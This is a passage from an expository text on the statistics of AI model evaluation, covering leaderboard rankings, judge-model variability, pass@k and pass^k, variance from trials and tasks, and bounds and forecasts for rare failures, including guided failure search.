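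"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" also checks published claims of improvement on Procgen, a set of 16 games. For each claim, it estimates the probability of improvement, which is the chance that the new algorithm beats the older one on a randomly chosen game. UCB-DrAC had been reported as better than PLR, but its chance of beating PLR was only 40–50%. For several other claimed improvements, the chance was 50–70%. These results are weaker evidence against the claims than they may seem, because when scores are skewed, an algorithm can have the higher mean and still lose most comparisons.

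The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at NeurIPS and came with a software library, *rliable*, that computes these measures. Researchers have since extended some of its advice to language models. In 2026, for instance, Gideoni and colleagues recommended the probability of improvement for agent scaffolds. For pass-or-fail benchmarks, however, Hariri and colleagues recommend a score that ranks models in the same order as the plain mean, and their results offer little reason to prefer anything more elaborate.

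### Leaderboards built from votes

Some public leaderboards use votes instead of scores. On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two models and picks the better one. Each vote is a round of win counting and doesn't record how much better the answer was. Many pairs of models are rarely or never compared, and new models keep being added, so a simple tally would favour models that happened to be paired with weak ones.

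The standard remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor a positive strength α and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\alpha_A}{\alpha_A + \alpha_B}$$

A program then searches for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Suppose Model A beats Model B three times in four (odds of 3 to 1), and B beats Model C two times in three (2 to 1). The Bradley–Terry model multiplies the odds and predicts that A will beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

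Bradley–Terry gives every competitor a single number, so it always produces an order, possibly with ties. The three models in the earlier circle, each of which beat the next in five rounds out of nine, would all receive the same strength if every pair met equally often. Painsky (2026), in *Who is the Winning Algorithm?*, objects that most real comparisons lack the structure Bradley–Terry assumes, and that even independent, normally distributed scores violate it. With such scores, the error can be small. If three models have mean scores of 0, 1 and 2 and standard deviations of 1, each beats the next one down 76% of the time. Bradley–Terry then predicts that the best will beat the worst in 91% of rounds, compared with a true figure of 92%.

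Ties can cause more trouble. Hariri and colleagues constructed this example, in which three models attempt eight pass-or-fail questions once each:

| Number of questions | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | fail | pass | pass |
| 3 | pass | fail | fail |
| 3 | pass | pass | fail |
| **Total passed** | **6** | **5** | **2** |

Model A passes the most questions and beats Model B by three rounds to two. But if the evaluator drops ties, Bradley–Terry ranks B first, with strengths of about 4.6 for B, 4.5 for A and 1 for C. B won all three of its decided rounds against C, while A won six of eight. This ranking leaves out the five rounds that B and C tied.

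Counting each tie as half a win for both sides puts A back in first place. More generally, if ties count as halves and all pairs meet equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks competitors by total points, which in pass-or-fail tests gives the same order as mean accuracy. Consistent with this, a version of Bradley–Terry that models ties explicitly matched the order by mean accuracy on all four competition benchmarks, whereas the version that dropped ties matched it only on HMMT 2025.

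Counting first places and counting head-to-head wins can give different orders, as with the three pies. Painsky imagines three algorithms on five data sets. Algorithm A finishes first once and second four times, and B finishes first twice and last three times. C must then have two first places, one second and two thirds. A has the fewest first places, but it beats each rival head to head on three of the five data sets.

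Painsky wants to predict which algorithm will come first on the next data set. The standard estimate is each algorithm's share of first places so far. He argues that lower places also carry information, so he gives them some weight. With five data sets, his most cautious formula puts 11/12 of the weight on first places and 1/12 on second places.

None of these refinements accounts for the size of each win or loss. The model that earns 10 in 99% of trials and loses 2,000 in the other 1% wins 99% of its rounds against a model that always earns 8, so Bradley–Terry rates it 99 times as strong. On the chess-style scale common on leaderboards, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, it would lead by about 800 points.

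### When the judge's verdicts change

A language model can replace the human voters, but it doesn't always give the same verdict twice. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how much this matters. Ten models each answered the prompts of three benchmarks once, and judging models assessed the stored answers ten times at temperature 0. On two of the benchmarks, Arena-Hard with 500 prompts and AlpacaEval 2 with 805, the judge compared each answer with a fixed reference answer, and a model's rank depended on how often its answers beat the reference.

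With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, two repetitions disagreed on about 5% of verdicts. About 13% of verdicts changed at least once in ten repetitions, and for those, two repetitions disagreed roughly 40% of the time.

The aggregate ranking was much steadier. The top model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten repetitions, and no model went from beating the reference overall to losing to it. The only swap Ayyagari singles out for this judge was between two Llama models, which changed places on AlpacaEval in four of the ten repetitions.

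A rough calculation explains both results. If two repetitions disagree with probability f, and every change is between a win and a loss, a single verdict has a variance of f/2. Over N prompts, the win rate then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{2N}}$$

For AlpacaEval this is about 0.6 percentage points, or 0.8 for the difference between two models. Most models were more than 0.8 points apart. The two Llama models had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%. A gap of 0.3 points should reverse in about 36% of repetitions, close to the four in ten that Ayyagari observed.

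Repeating the judging doesn't remove the uncertainty from using a limited set of prompts. Ayyagari resampled the prompts and verdicts, much as Agarwal and colleagues had recommended resampling runs. Of the nine adjacent pairs in the ranking, six on Arena-Hard and four on AlpacaEval were too close to separate. A judge that never changed a verdict would have left the same number unresolved, so more repetitions mostly wouldn't help with these pairs, though more prompts would.

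Results differed for other judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inconsistent on only 0.13% of Arena-Hard verdicts, compared with about 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The top three in Sonnet's ranking changed between more than half of all pairs of repetitions. Some of the difference between the two judges may come from the provider's servers returning stored answers, which Ayyagari did not rule out.

Changing the judge changed the ranking more than repeating the judging did. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ordered about 13 of the 45 model pairs differently. This may overstate their disagreement, because a length limit cut off about 13% of the answers on that benchmark, and judges may treat unfinished answers differently. On AlpacaEval, where few answers were cut off, the judges that completed the test agreed closely, with τ between 0.87 and 0.96.

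The judges also differed in severity. On the third benchmark, MT-Bench, they scored answers from 1 to 10, and their average scores ranged from 7.6 to 9.6. A model could therefore pass or fail a release standard of 8 depending on the judge.

Averaging hides rare failures along with random changes in verdicts. On Arena-Hard, one disastrous answer that turns a win into a loss lowers a model's win rate by 0.2 percentage points. By the same rough formula, random changes in Gemini's verdicts alone move the win rate by about 0.7 points. An evaluator who looks only at the ranking therefore has almost no chance of noticing that answer, however many times the judge is rerun.

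## Repeated success and the uncertainty of the estimate

Suppose Model A always passes half of its tasks and never passes the other half, while Model B passes each task half of the time. Both have an average pass rate of 50%, so a leaderboard would show a tie. But retrying a failed task never helps with Model A and often works with Model B. Someone who needs a particular job done correctly every night would prefer Model A if that job is among the tasks it passes.

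Two measures separate these models. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. pass@k became standard in tests of code generation, and τ-bench introduced pass^k for agents. If a model passes task i with probability $p_i$, its trials are independent, and there are M tasks, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i^{\,k}$$

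With k = 1, both are simply the mean pass rate. With k = 2 and one task of each kind, the models compare as follows:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean | pass^2 | pass@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The mean ties the models, pass^2 puts A first, and pass@2 puts B first. This reversal is no accident of the numbers, because for any task

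$$\left[1-(1-p)^2\right] + p^2 = 2p$$

Pass@2 and pass^2 always add up to twice the mean success rate. So if two models have the same mean, the one that scores higher on pass@2 scores lower on pass^2 by the same amount.

### Retrying a task and repeating it

pass@k describes a user who can make k attempts and recognise a success among them. A programmer with a thorough set of automatic tests is close to this position. If the checker makes mistakes, pass@k can be far too optimistic. Suppose a model solves a task in 10% of attempts, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. pass@20 is 88%. But a user who takes the first accepted answer within 20 attempts gets a correct one only 52% of the time and a wrong one 47% of the time.

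Failed attempts also have to be harmless. If a model attempts a refund twenty times, it could send money to the wrong person on any attempt, and checking the result afterwards doesn't reverse the payment.

pass^k describes unattended repetition, where nobody checks the results and every one has to be right. Schmid's *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025) gives the example of a customer-support agent that fails every third request. If it has a two-thirds chance on a routine request that comes in five times a day, it handles all five correctly on only 13% of days.

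pass^k assumes that the same task comes back each time, which isn't true of most customer support. If two customers bring requests drawn independently from the two tasks in the table, each model has a 0.25 chance of satisfying both customers, because each request has a 0.5 chance of success. For a stream of requests drawn this way, the mean pass rate determines how likely a run of successes is. But pass^k still shows whether the same customers keep getting failures, as they would with Model A.

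### Estimating both measures from a few trials

An evaluator doesn't know $p_i$, only that the model passed c of n trials at the task. The standard estimates are

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The formula for pass^k gives the share of those choices that contain only passes. If a model passed two of four trials, there are six possible pairs, one with two passes and one with two failures. The estimates are 1/6 for pass^2 and 5/6 for pass@2. The evaluator computes them for each task and then averages over tasks.

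Raising the observed pass rate to the power k, which would give (2/4)² = 1/4 for pass^2, is a biased way to estimate pass^k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that this shortcut lets the same trial count twice and overestimates pass^k on average. For a model with a true pass rate of 0.5 and four trials per task, the shortcut averages 0.31, but the true value is 0.25. The standard formulas are unbiased but need at least k trials per task.

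It is also a mistake to start from the overall pass rate instead of the rates for each task. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated both measures from ten trials per task for their coding agents:

| Agent | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 with the nano-agent scaffold | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of passing each task, its pass^5 would be 0.5% and its pass@5 would be 88%. The real figures are much closer together because the agent almost always passes some tasks and almost never passes others. Its results combine the patterns of Model A and Model B.

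### Luck in the trials

Many published scores come from one trial per task. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how reliable such scores are by running twelve configurations ten times each on 500 software problems, for 60,000 trials in all. The configurations covered three models with two scaffolds each, at temperature 0 and at the model's recommended temperature.

A configuration's best and worst scores across ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. The standard deviation between passes was 1.5 points in the median configuration and 1.8 in the most variable one. Temperature 0 didn't make the scores steadier, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's average with nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%, so evaluators who use it to run fewer trials may measure a worse agent.

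Developers often claim gains of two or three points. If scores follow a bell curve, as these roughly did, and have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two passes by the same agent will differ by at least two points about a third of the time. A developer who tries several changes and runs each one once will probably find an apparent improvement even if none of the changes has any effect.

The number of passes that each agent needs depends on the standard deviation σ and on the gain δ that the evaluator wants to detect:

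$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of size δ. Halving δ quadruples the number of passes needed. With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a two-point gain takes nine passes per agent and detecting a one-point gain takes 36, the same numbers Bjarnason and colleagues report.

### Luck in the choice of tasks

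These calculations treat the 500 problems as fixed, but a model can also be lucky in which problems it gets. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) raised this possibility about benchmark comparisons generally. More trials on the same 500 problems don't remove this uncertainty, just as repeated judging didn't remove it in Ayyagari's study.

Milletarì and Kundu combine both kinds of luck in one formula. Let τ² be the variance of the true pass rates between tasks, and let w be the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the variance of a single pass-or-fail trial within a task. With M tasks and n trials at each, the mean pass rate has variance

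$$\text{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\tau^2 + w/n}{M}$$

More trials per task reduce only the part that contains w. More tasks reduce both parts.

In their numerical example, a simulated model attempts 20 tasks 20 times each, with each task's true pass rate drawn at random between 0 and 1. The model passes 48.25% of the 400 trials. Treating these as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 0.025 and a 95% interval from about 43% to 53%, while grouping the trials by task gives a standard error of 0.073 and an interval from 34% to 63%.

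The smaller figure would have been about right if the model had attempted 400 different tasks once each. With only 20 tasks, even unlimited trials would leave a standard error of about 0.065. If the evaluator only wants to know how well the model does on these 20 tasks, the correct standard error is even smaller than the smaller figure, at 0.020, because luck in the choice of tasks no longer matters. That may be enough for a company whose agent will do only those 20 tasks. Most release decisions concern tasks that nobody has written down yet, so the larger error applies. It also assumes that the 20 tasks are a fair sample of those the model will be given.

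For a fixed total number of trials, the formula favours breadth. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) shows that the variance of the mean is smallest with one trial at each of as many tasks as possible. This changes if each task has a cost of its own. If a new task costs as much as r trials, the best number of trials per task is about

$$n^{*} = \sqrt{r\,\frac{w}{\tau^2}}$$

In the simulated example, w is twice τ², so if writing and checking a task costs as much as 50 trials, each task should get ten trials. Estimating pass^k takes at least k trials per task, whatever the costs. With only one trial per task, an evaluator cannot tell Model A from Model B.

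### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Because the overall easiness of shared tasks cancels in a comparison, the evaluator should subtract one model's pass rate from the other's on each task and study the differences. Writing $D_i$ for the difference between the true pass rates on task i, the average difference has variance

$$\frac{\text{Var}(D_i) + (w_A + w_B)/n}{M}$$

If one model is exactly five points better on every task, Var(D_i) is zero and the only remaining variance comes from randomness in the trials. Extra trials are then much more useful than they are for estimating a single model's level.

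Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that real comparisons are often closer to this case. Across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, luck in the trials usually contributed more to the paired difference than luck in the questions. For HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang gives the gap that typical models need before it counts as significant at the 5% level:

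| Method | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2–4 points |

Neither method achieves much alone. New questions would also reduce the error, but a benchmark usually has a fixed number of them, so an evaluator can add trials instead.

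Wang also offers a rule of thumb for judging other people's results. When both models answered each of M questions once, the standard error of the paired difference is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{M}}$$

where $\bar p$ is one model's score. Bjarnason and colleagues imagine a claimed improvement from 31% to 33%. On 500 tasks, the standard error is about 2.1 points, so the gain is smaller than one standard error.

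### A gain that disappears with retries

The choice of k can determine whether a new version of a model looks better than the old one. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b with a version given reinforcement fine-tuning, which is further training that rewards successful attempts. They tested both on Thinkingbox, a set of 507 simulated business tasks in five areas, including booking, insurance and banking support.

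The fine-tuned model's mean pass rate was higher in all five areas, by 4 to 15 points and about 9 on average. At pass@5 the difference between the two models was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 their scores were almost the same. The pass^k estimates improved more. Both models failed 35 of the tasks in every trial. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that the training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve and did not enable it to solve many new ones.

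For example, suppose training raises the pass rate on a task from 30% to 50%. Pass@20 was already 99.9% and can hardly rise, while pass^5 goes from 0.2% to 3%. A company that retries with a dependable checker would solve nearly the same set of tasks with either model, though on this task it would need two attempts on average instead of more than three. A company that runs the agent unattended would get a real improvement.

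The published standard errors for the gains, about one point in each area, match what random variation between trials alone would produce with 20 trials per task. They therefore measure uncertainty about the gains on these 507 tasks and are probably too small for gains on new tasks. The overall gain would still be almost four standard errors above zero if an evaluator ignored the pairing and fully accounted for random variation in the choice of tasks.

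An average gain can also hide declines on individual tasks. The observed pass rate rose on 291 tasks and fell on 126. Some of those declines are due to chance, but a customer who depends on one of the affected tasks would want to know about them.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, found something similar when they gave two models three attempts at each of 90 cases of diagnosing faults in web services. Moving from GPT-6 Luna to the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 points. The share solved in some attempts but not all fell from about a third to 7–8%, so the share solved every time must have risen by at least 26 points. Luna's scores also varied much more between passes. With the Codex coding agent, Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76% in its three passes, while Sol's scores stayed within about a point of each other.

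### When a handful of tasks decides the ranking

pass^k becomes fragile when few tasks survive every trial. Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026), in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, introduced XiangqiBench, which consists of 119 endgames in Chinese chess that the attacker can win by force. A language model plays the attacker, usually against a strong chess program, and has to deliver checkmate. Twelve models played each position three times with the board in view.

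Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, winning 22.1% of its games. It won at least once on 46 positions, for a pass@3 of 38.7%, but won all three games on only seven, for a pass^3 of 5.9%. A standard 95% interval for seven out of 119 positions is about 3% to 12%.

Chai and colleagues also recalculated the scores on random subsets of the positions. On subsets of ten, pass^3 was zero 50.6% of the time for Gemini and 75.5% of the time for GPT-5.5, the runner-up. Gemini had seven reliable positions among the 119, so a random ten will miss all of them about half the time. When both models score zero, pass^3 cannot rank them. The mean pass rate also varied widely on subsets this small, mostly between 3% and 43%, but it still gave some indication of how good the model was.

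Further down the table, single positions decide the order. Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 each won one position three times and never won any other position. This gives them the same pass^3 as Claude Opus 4.7, which won more than six times as many games. DeepSeek V4 Pro won about half as many games as Claude but ranks above it on pass^3 because it has two reliable positions and Claude has one.

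Even the order of the top two is uncertain. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses McNemar's test for such comparisons. The test uses only the tasks that one side solves in every run and the other doesn't. GPT-5.5 won all three games on three positions, and Gemini did so on seven. The evidence for Gemini is strongest if its seven positions include all of GPT-5.5's three. The models then differ on four positions, all in Gemini's favour. If the two models were equally reliable, all four would favour the same model one time in eight, so this is weak evidence, and any other overlap would make it weaker. The mean pass rates, 22.1% against 9.0%, separate the two far better because they also include positions where a model won only one or two of the three games.

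An evaluator who needs pass^k should therefore plan for many more tasks than they would need to estimate the mean, especially if the tasks are hard. A smaller k also helps. Gemini's pass^2 was 11.2%, almost twice its pass^3, so the pass^2 estimate depends less on a few positions.

### What to report with a ranking

A report should give the number of tasks and the number of trials per task separately. "1,500 trials" could mean 1,500 tasks tried once each or 15 tasks tried 100 times each, and the simulated example shows how much the difference matters. The report should also mention if many tasks are variants of one another, because an evaluator learns less from ten versions of the same refund task than from ten unrelated tasks.

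For each pair of models that the ranking puts in order, readers need the paired difference and its interval. The calculation is short. Take the difference $d_i$ between the two observed pass rates on each task, find the standard deviation s of these differences, and divide by the square root of the number of tasks:

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{M}}$$

This interval accounts for luck in both the trials and the tasks, since both affect each $d_i$. Suppose Model A leads Model B by three points on 300 tasks with five trials each, and the differences have a standard deviation of 35 points. The standard error is 2.0 points and the interval runs from −1 to 7, so the order could easily reverse on new tasks. The same method works for pass@k and pass^k, using each task's estimate in place of its pass rate. When only a few tasks separate the models, as in XiangqiBench, reporting the counts and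 using an exact test is better.

Separate error bars for each model can't replace a paired comparison, because they don't show how much of the chance variation the two models share. Wang points out that this makes paired comparison awkward for leaderboards, which have one line per model. Publishing the results for each task solves the problem, because readers can then compare the two models they are choosing between. They are still likely to find some false differences. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and if all twelve were equally good, about three of the intervals for those pairs would exclude zero by chance.

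## How many trials it takes to see a rare failure

An aggregation rule works only on recorded trials, so a failure that never happened during the test cannot affect the result. If a model fails at rate p and its trials are independent, the probability that n trials contain no failure is

$$(1-p)^n$$

At a failure rate of 1%, 30 trials miss the failure 74% of the time and 300 trials miss it 5% of the time. When a test misses it, the model that earns 10 in 99% of trials and loses 2,000 in the rest has a mean of 10 and a worst score of 10, and it passes a rule that rejects any model with a serious failure. A more cautious rule doesn't help, because the results contain no failure to penalize. This problem is separate from people's tendency to neglect rare outcomes that they have seen.

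### The rule of three

A clean test still counts against high failure rates, because a model with a high rate would probably have failed. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The rule of three says that if none of n independent trials fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so zero failures in 300 trials give a bound of about 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They advised using it when there are more than 30 patients. At 30, the rule gives 10%, compared with 9.5% from the exact calculation.

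If n trials contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. With one failure it rises to about 4.7/n, and with two to about 6.3/n. One failure in 300 trials therefore gives an upper bound of about 1.6%.

The 95% describes the test, so it doesn't give the probability that a particular model's failure rate is below 1%. Suppose a company tests 100 versions of a model, of which 90 fail in 1% of trials and ten never fail. If a version passes by completing 300 trials without a failure, all ten good versions pass, along with between four and five of the bad ones on average. About 31% of the versions that pass therefore have the 1% failure rate, even though each has a 95% upper bound of 1%.

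The bound is also a poor basis for ranking. Two identical models, one with 100 clean trials and the other with 1,000, get bounds of 3% and 0.3%, so the ranking shows only which model was tested more. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about such comparisons and adds that combining several bounds compounds their pessimism. If two components each have n clean trials, adding their bounds gives 6/n for the pair, but the same trials support a joint bound of 3/n.

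### From test trials to real use

Whether a bound is good enough depends on exposure, the number of times people will use the model in conditions where the failure could occur. With an exposure of N uses, the probability of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

A model that fails once in 100,000 uses will fail about ten times in a million uses, and the probability that it fails at least once is 99.995%. But 99% of tests with 1,000 trials would show no failures. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, and even then a rate just below that remains possible. If a company wants to keep the probability of any failure in a million uses below 10%, the failure rate must be at most about 1 in 9.5 million, and showing that takes about 28 million trials without a failure.

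Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the problem as a prediction. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer has no other information about it. Under their model of ignorance, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A program that has run for some time without failing has only an even chance of running that long again without a failure. By the same reasoning, 300,000 trials without a failure give a 23% chance that the next million uses will have none.

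Comparing two models on a rare failure takes even more trials. The earlier formula for detecting a gain, with its 5% limit on false alarms and 80% chance of detection, applies if the variance is the average of p(1 − p) over the two models. For failure rates of 1% and 2%, it gives about 2,300 trials per model, nearly eight times as many as it takes to rule out a 1% rate when no trial fails. For rates of 1 and 2 in 100,000, it gives about 2.4 million per model.

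### Why testing alone cannot establish very low rates

Butler and Finelli (1993) examined the same problem for aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Software at that limit fails about once in ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait an average of 114 years, and a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

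Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait drops to 16 days.

Language models partly fit this exception, since evaluators can run thousands of copies at once. A large developer may be able to afford a million short conversations. But a million agent trials of eight hours each would take about 900 years if run one after another, or more than a month if run 10,000 at a time.

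Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Testing is then limited by how far people can trust the test software and the method for judging results. They also said they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

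In AI evaluations, a grader judges the result of each trial. If the grader recognises only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate from n apparently clean trials doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If it also raises a false alarm in one trial in 1,000, someone has to check about 300 false alarms in a test of 300,000 trials.

### Using evidence from before the test

An evaluator usually knows something about the failure rate before testing begins. In a Bayesian analysis, the evaluator expresses that knowledge as a probability distribution, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. If there was already good reason to expect a low rate, the evaluator needs fewer trials without a failure to conclude that the rate is low.

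Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give a medical example. Doctors inject patients with a contrast agent before some X-rays, and the standard agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of them. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the known risk of the old one. Winkler and colleagues instead used a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% probability that the risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, their 95% bound fell to 0.11%.

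Much of that gain came from the shape of the prior. Winkler and colleagues turned their two judgements into a full distribution by fitting a curve from a standard family, the beta distributions. The fitted curve also gives a probability of about two thirds that the risk is below one in a million, before any patient has received the new agent. Expecting the new agent to be roughly as risky as the old one doesn't imply that. A deliberately neutral prior doesn't solve the problem either, because Winkler and colleagues showed that different priors of this kind give bounds from almost zero up to 1.8% for the same 167 patients.

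Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid choosing a full curve. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks only for a statement such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million". It then finds the least favourable prior that is consistent with the statement. Let θ be the confidence, ε the rate in the statement and p the higher rate that the evaluator wants to exclude. After n clean trials, the worst case puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. The confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is then at least

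$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

The table applies this to a target of 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence, with ε set at one in a million.

| Confidence before testing that the rate is below one in a million | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

Strong earlier evidence greatly reduces the amount of testing needed, but a 50% belief doesn't reduce it below what the rule of three requires. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that relatively high prior confidence could make testing autonomous vehicles feasible.

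The earlier belief needs evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest the record of similar systems, or checks on a simple safety mechanism that can stop the main system. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical about how much a good record can prove. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer knew nothing beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

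Five successful models give 86%, and by the formula above the new model would still need about 128,000 clean trials. A model counts as successful here only if its failure rate was below one in a million, which nobody could know until people had used it a great deal. The calculation also assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, which is doubtful if it has new abilities.

Research on autonomous vehicles has extended the method to systems that change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that carries over evidence from before an update, provided the assessor can justify assuming that the update was an improvement. It also describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys a system in stages and failure-free use at each stage supports the next. For the same total use, deploying in stages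 doesn't make a first failure less likely, but it lets the company stop after that failure instead of discovering several at once.

### Looking for failures on purpose

Random trials are inefficient because most of them repeat situations that the model handles easily. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) concentrated on difficult situations in two simulations, a racing car that must not hit a wall and a human-like body that must not fall over. They trained a neural network to predict from the starting conditions how likely the agent was to fail. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learned from earlier, weaker versions of them. They then ran the finished agent on the starting conditions with the highest predicted risk.

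The table gives the typical number of trials needed to find one failure and the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time.

| | Random trials | Guided trials |
|---|---|---|
| Car, first failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Body, first failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Car, failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Body, failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

In the median case, the search cut the number of trials to the first failure by a factor of 198 for the car and 3,100 for the body. Including the time to train the network, it was 27 times faster for the car and 61 times faster for the body. Estimating the failure rate saved much less, with 14 and 34 times fewer trials, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop after finding one.

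The guided search found a fall about once in 33 trials, while the natural rate was one in 110,000. A report that the body "fell in 3% of tests" would overstate the natural rate by a factor of more than 3,000. No standard correction exists because this factor varies between agents, ranging from 65 to 250 across the five car agents alone.

Importance sampling makes the correction possible if the tester controls how often each situation appears. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in real use and Q(x) its probability in the test. Each failure then counts with a weight of P(x)/Q(x):

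$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_t)}{Q(x_t)}\,c_t$$

where c is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose a customer-service model fails in 1% of requests about closed accounts and never in other requests. Closed accounts make up 1% of real requests, so the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who runs 2,000 random trials has an 82% chance of seeing no failure. If half of the 2,000 trials concern closed accounts, about ten will fail. The raw rate is 0.5%, but each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and the weighted estimate is 1 in 10,000.

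The estimate is correct on average only if every situation that can cause a failure has some chance of appearing in the test. If the evaluator leaves out requests in Welsh, failures in Welsh add nothing to the estimate. If the test includes a situation too rarely, a single failure there can change the estimate a lot. In the example, requests about other accounts have a weight of 0.99/0.5, or about 2, so one failure among them would add 1 in 1,000 to the estimate, ten times as much as all the closed-account failures together. According to Uesato and colleagues, the estimate's variance is lowest when the test includes each situation in proportion to its natural frequency times the square root of its failure probability.

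Guided testing can also help with ranking. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the simulated body. Under random testing, 36 never failed, so the testers could only choose among them by chance. With guided testing, they selected a version that was more than three times as robust. This works only if the finished agent fails in ways similar to its weaker predecessors.

A person who tries one trick after another to make a model misbehave doesn't draw situations with known probabilities, so there are no weights to apply. The failures they find prove that the model can misbehave, and developers can use them to fix it, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary users will meet such failures. For deliberate misuse, the number of attempts a skilled tester needs is useful to know, because attackers will be searching too.

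### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A prompt can be dangerous even if the model gave a harmless answer in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They look at how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of prompts, and extend the trend to forecast failures that have not yet happened.

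Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. With ten times as many prompts, the exponent shrinks in magnitude by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another quarter, the magnitude will be 4.5 for 10,000 prompts and about 3.4 for 100,000. An evaluator who tested only 1,000 prompts would therefore forecast a probability of about 1 in 2,400 for the riskiest of 100,000.

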